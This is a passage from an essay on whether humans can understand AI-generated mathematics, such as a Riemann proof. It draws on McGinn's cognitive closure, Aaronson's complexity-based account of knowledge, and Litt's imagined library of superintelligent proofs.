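A hard problem that people will solve next century may feel the same as one they can never solve. McGinn admits that a long history of failure does not prove that a problem is unsolvable. He notes that John Locke thought humans could never attain a true science of matter, and that Locke now seems to have been wrong.

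Chomsky thinks Locke had a point. Isaac Newton found it absurd that one body could pull on another across empty space, and in Chomsky's view physicists never made this intelligible, but stopped trying to make the world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it. In Albert Einstein's theory, gravity no longer acts at a distance, which complicates this history. But curved space-time is hardly easier to picture than Newton's force, so whether physicists overcame the limit or gave up depends on what counts as understanding.

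Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish having a true theory from grasping it intuitively. In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of two places at once. Physicists can calculate accurately with this idea even if nobody can make intuitive sense of it. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence concerns only our lack of intuitive understanding, so it doesn't show that a true theory of consciousness is out of reach. They are right, but they acknowledge that they have not shown that every true theory is within human reach.

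Someone who fails to grasp a theory may lack the feeling of understanding it or the abilities that make up understanding. Physicists who find quantum mechanics bizarre lack only the feeling, since they can still explain experiments with the theory, apply it to new ones and find mistakes in one another's calculations. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, number theorists had a correct proof but could do almost none of these things with it.

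Deutsch told Patel that anyone who thinks a problem is insoluble should explain why, as logicians have done for statements that no method can decide. An AI that used a concept reliably could provide some evidence of cognitive closure by trying to teach it. If people learned many other ideas from the AI, but nobody could learn this one after years of good teaching, cognitive closure would be a reasonable explanation. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had only a few puzzles on each concept, which is far too little teaching for such a test.

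### What "in principle" leaves out

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that a large enough difference in the amount of work amounts to a difference in kind, such as the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book, even though both tasks are finite. Computer scientists compare tasks by how fast the work grows. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² steps, so doubling the number of digits quadruples the work. Trying every string of *n* binary symbols takes 2*ⁿ* steps, so adding one symbol doubles the work.

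Aaronson thinks people already rely on this difference when they talk about knowledge. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. A next prime certainly exists, and it is easy to write a program that would eventually find it, but nobody would have said it was known. Aaronson's explanation is that people had a quick way to get the digits of the first number from its description, but no method for the second that they could prove was as quick.

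Many formal theories of knowledge treat people as knowing everything that follows from what they know. Under these theories, anyone who had learned the rules of chess would know whether White can always force a win. Aaronson suggests that knowing often means being able to answer a range of questions in a reasonable time. On this view, a person can know that 43 × 37 is 1,591 (it equals 40² − 3²) and still not know the prime factors of 1,591 when asked for them.

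By the same reasoning, it is misleading to say that people can understand a proof if they would need a billion years to do so, just as it is misleading to say that a beginner at chess knows how a perfect game ends because they could eventually work it out.

Unlimited memory even undermines the ability test. Aaronson describes a table that lists a suitable reply at every point in every possible conversation up to some enormous length. The table is finite, though far too large to fit in the universe. A person who could consult it could explain, adapt and repair any proof by looking up what to say. Few people would call that understanding. The test works in practice because people have so little memory and time that they can pass it only if they have ideas that cover many cases.

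However, we can't use complexity theory to decide how much work is reasonable. It describes how work grows as problems get larger, while the Riemann proof is a single text. Under its definitions, a method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps also counts as efficient, although nobody could use it.

### A library of every proof

In February 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt imagined a library in which superintelligent AIs have collected every possible proof, where mathematicians can read anything but can never write a new proof. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that Litt thinks they would be excited and get straight to work, because their job is already "to try to understand things". Collas (2026) similarly regards theorems and proofs as the residue of mathematical work and human understanding as its product, in *Fundamental Mathematics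 in the Age of AI*.

The mathematicians in Litt's library would need a very good catalogue to find the volumes worth reading. Every correct sum of two 100-digit numbers has a short proof, so the library would contain nearly 10²⁰⁰ volumes on these sums alone. The mathematicians would also need to be able to finish a volume and turn it into ideas they could use.

Some volumes may have no version that a person could learn in a working life. Gödel's speed-up theorem implies that any formal system of arithmetic has theorems whose shortest proofs are enormously long, though a stronger system may have shorter ones. If a theorem had no proof that a person could learn, mathematicians could still use it and study the plan and some parts of its proof, but none of them would fully understand why it holds. They might also be unable to tell which volumes are like this. If a theorem has no proof shorter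 than a million lines in some system, checking every shorter text would establish that. The library would therefore contain a proof that no shorter proof exists, but perhaps only one that is much too long to read.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis predicts that formal mathematics will split into a layer that people understand, such as Mathlib, and a layer of correct results whose proofs nobody has understood. A reader replied that the split may not last, because a superhuman AI could also rewrite the proofs for people. The reply holds for proofs that are merely badly written, but rewriting can't help with a proof that people couldn't learn in any version. Ted Chiang described a world full of such work in a 2000 short story, in which enhanced "metahumans" do all the research and ordinary scientists spend their careers trying to interpret it.

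Litt's conclusion holds as long as people can learn enough of the important volumes. If the AIs also supplied the best possible explanation of every proof, mathematicians would still have plenty to understand, but their work would be more like a student's than a researcher's.

### Now, in a lifetime or in principle

A limit in principle would also limit what people can understand in a lifetime, but even without one, some things could take longer than a lifetime to understand. So even if Deutsch's argument from universality is sound, it shows only what people could understand in principle. He accepts that finding the shortest route through a large number of cities could take longer than the age of the universe.

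David Deutsch has also made a claim that bears more closely on what one person can learn in a lifetime. In *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he suggests that one person might understand everything that anybody understands, since this would not require memorising 600,000 species of beetle. For this to happen, deeper theories would have to replace details faster than new details accumulate. Jones's evidence that inventors work in ever narrower fields suggests that this has not been happening, at least in technology.

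McGinn and Chomsky also argue about what is possible in principle. If they are right that a particular theory is beyond human understanding, no amount of teaching will help. But most of their evidence is that people have not understood certain things so far, which shows only what people can't do now. Aaronson gives a good reason to care more about what people can do with a limited amount of work, and the natural limit for one person is a lifetime. Litt's mathematicians also need to understand their volumes within a lifetime, or at least divide them among colleagues.

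Specialists already understand the main theories that the Riemann proof draws on, so nothing suggests that the proof is closed to people in McGinn's sense. But one person may not have time in a career to learn all of those theories and see how the proof combines them.
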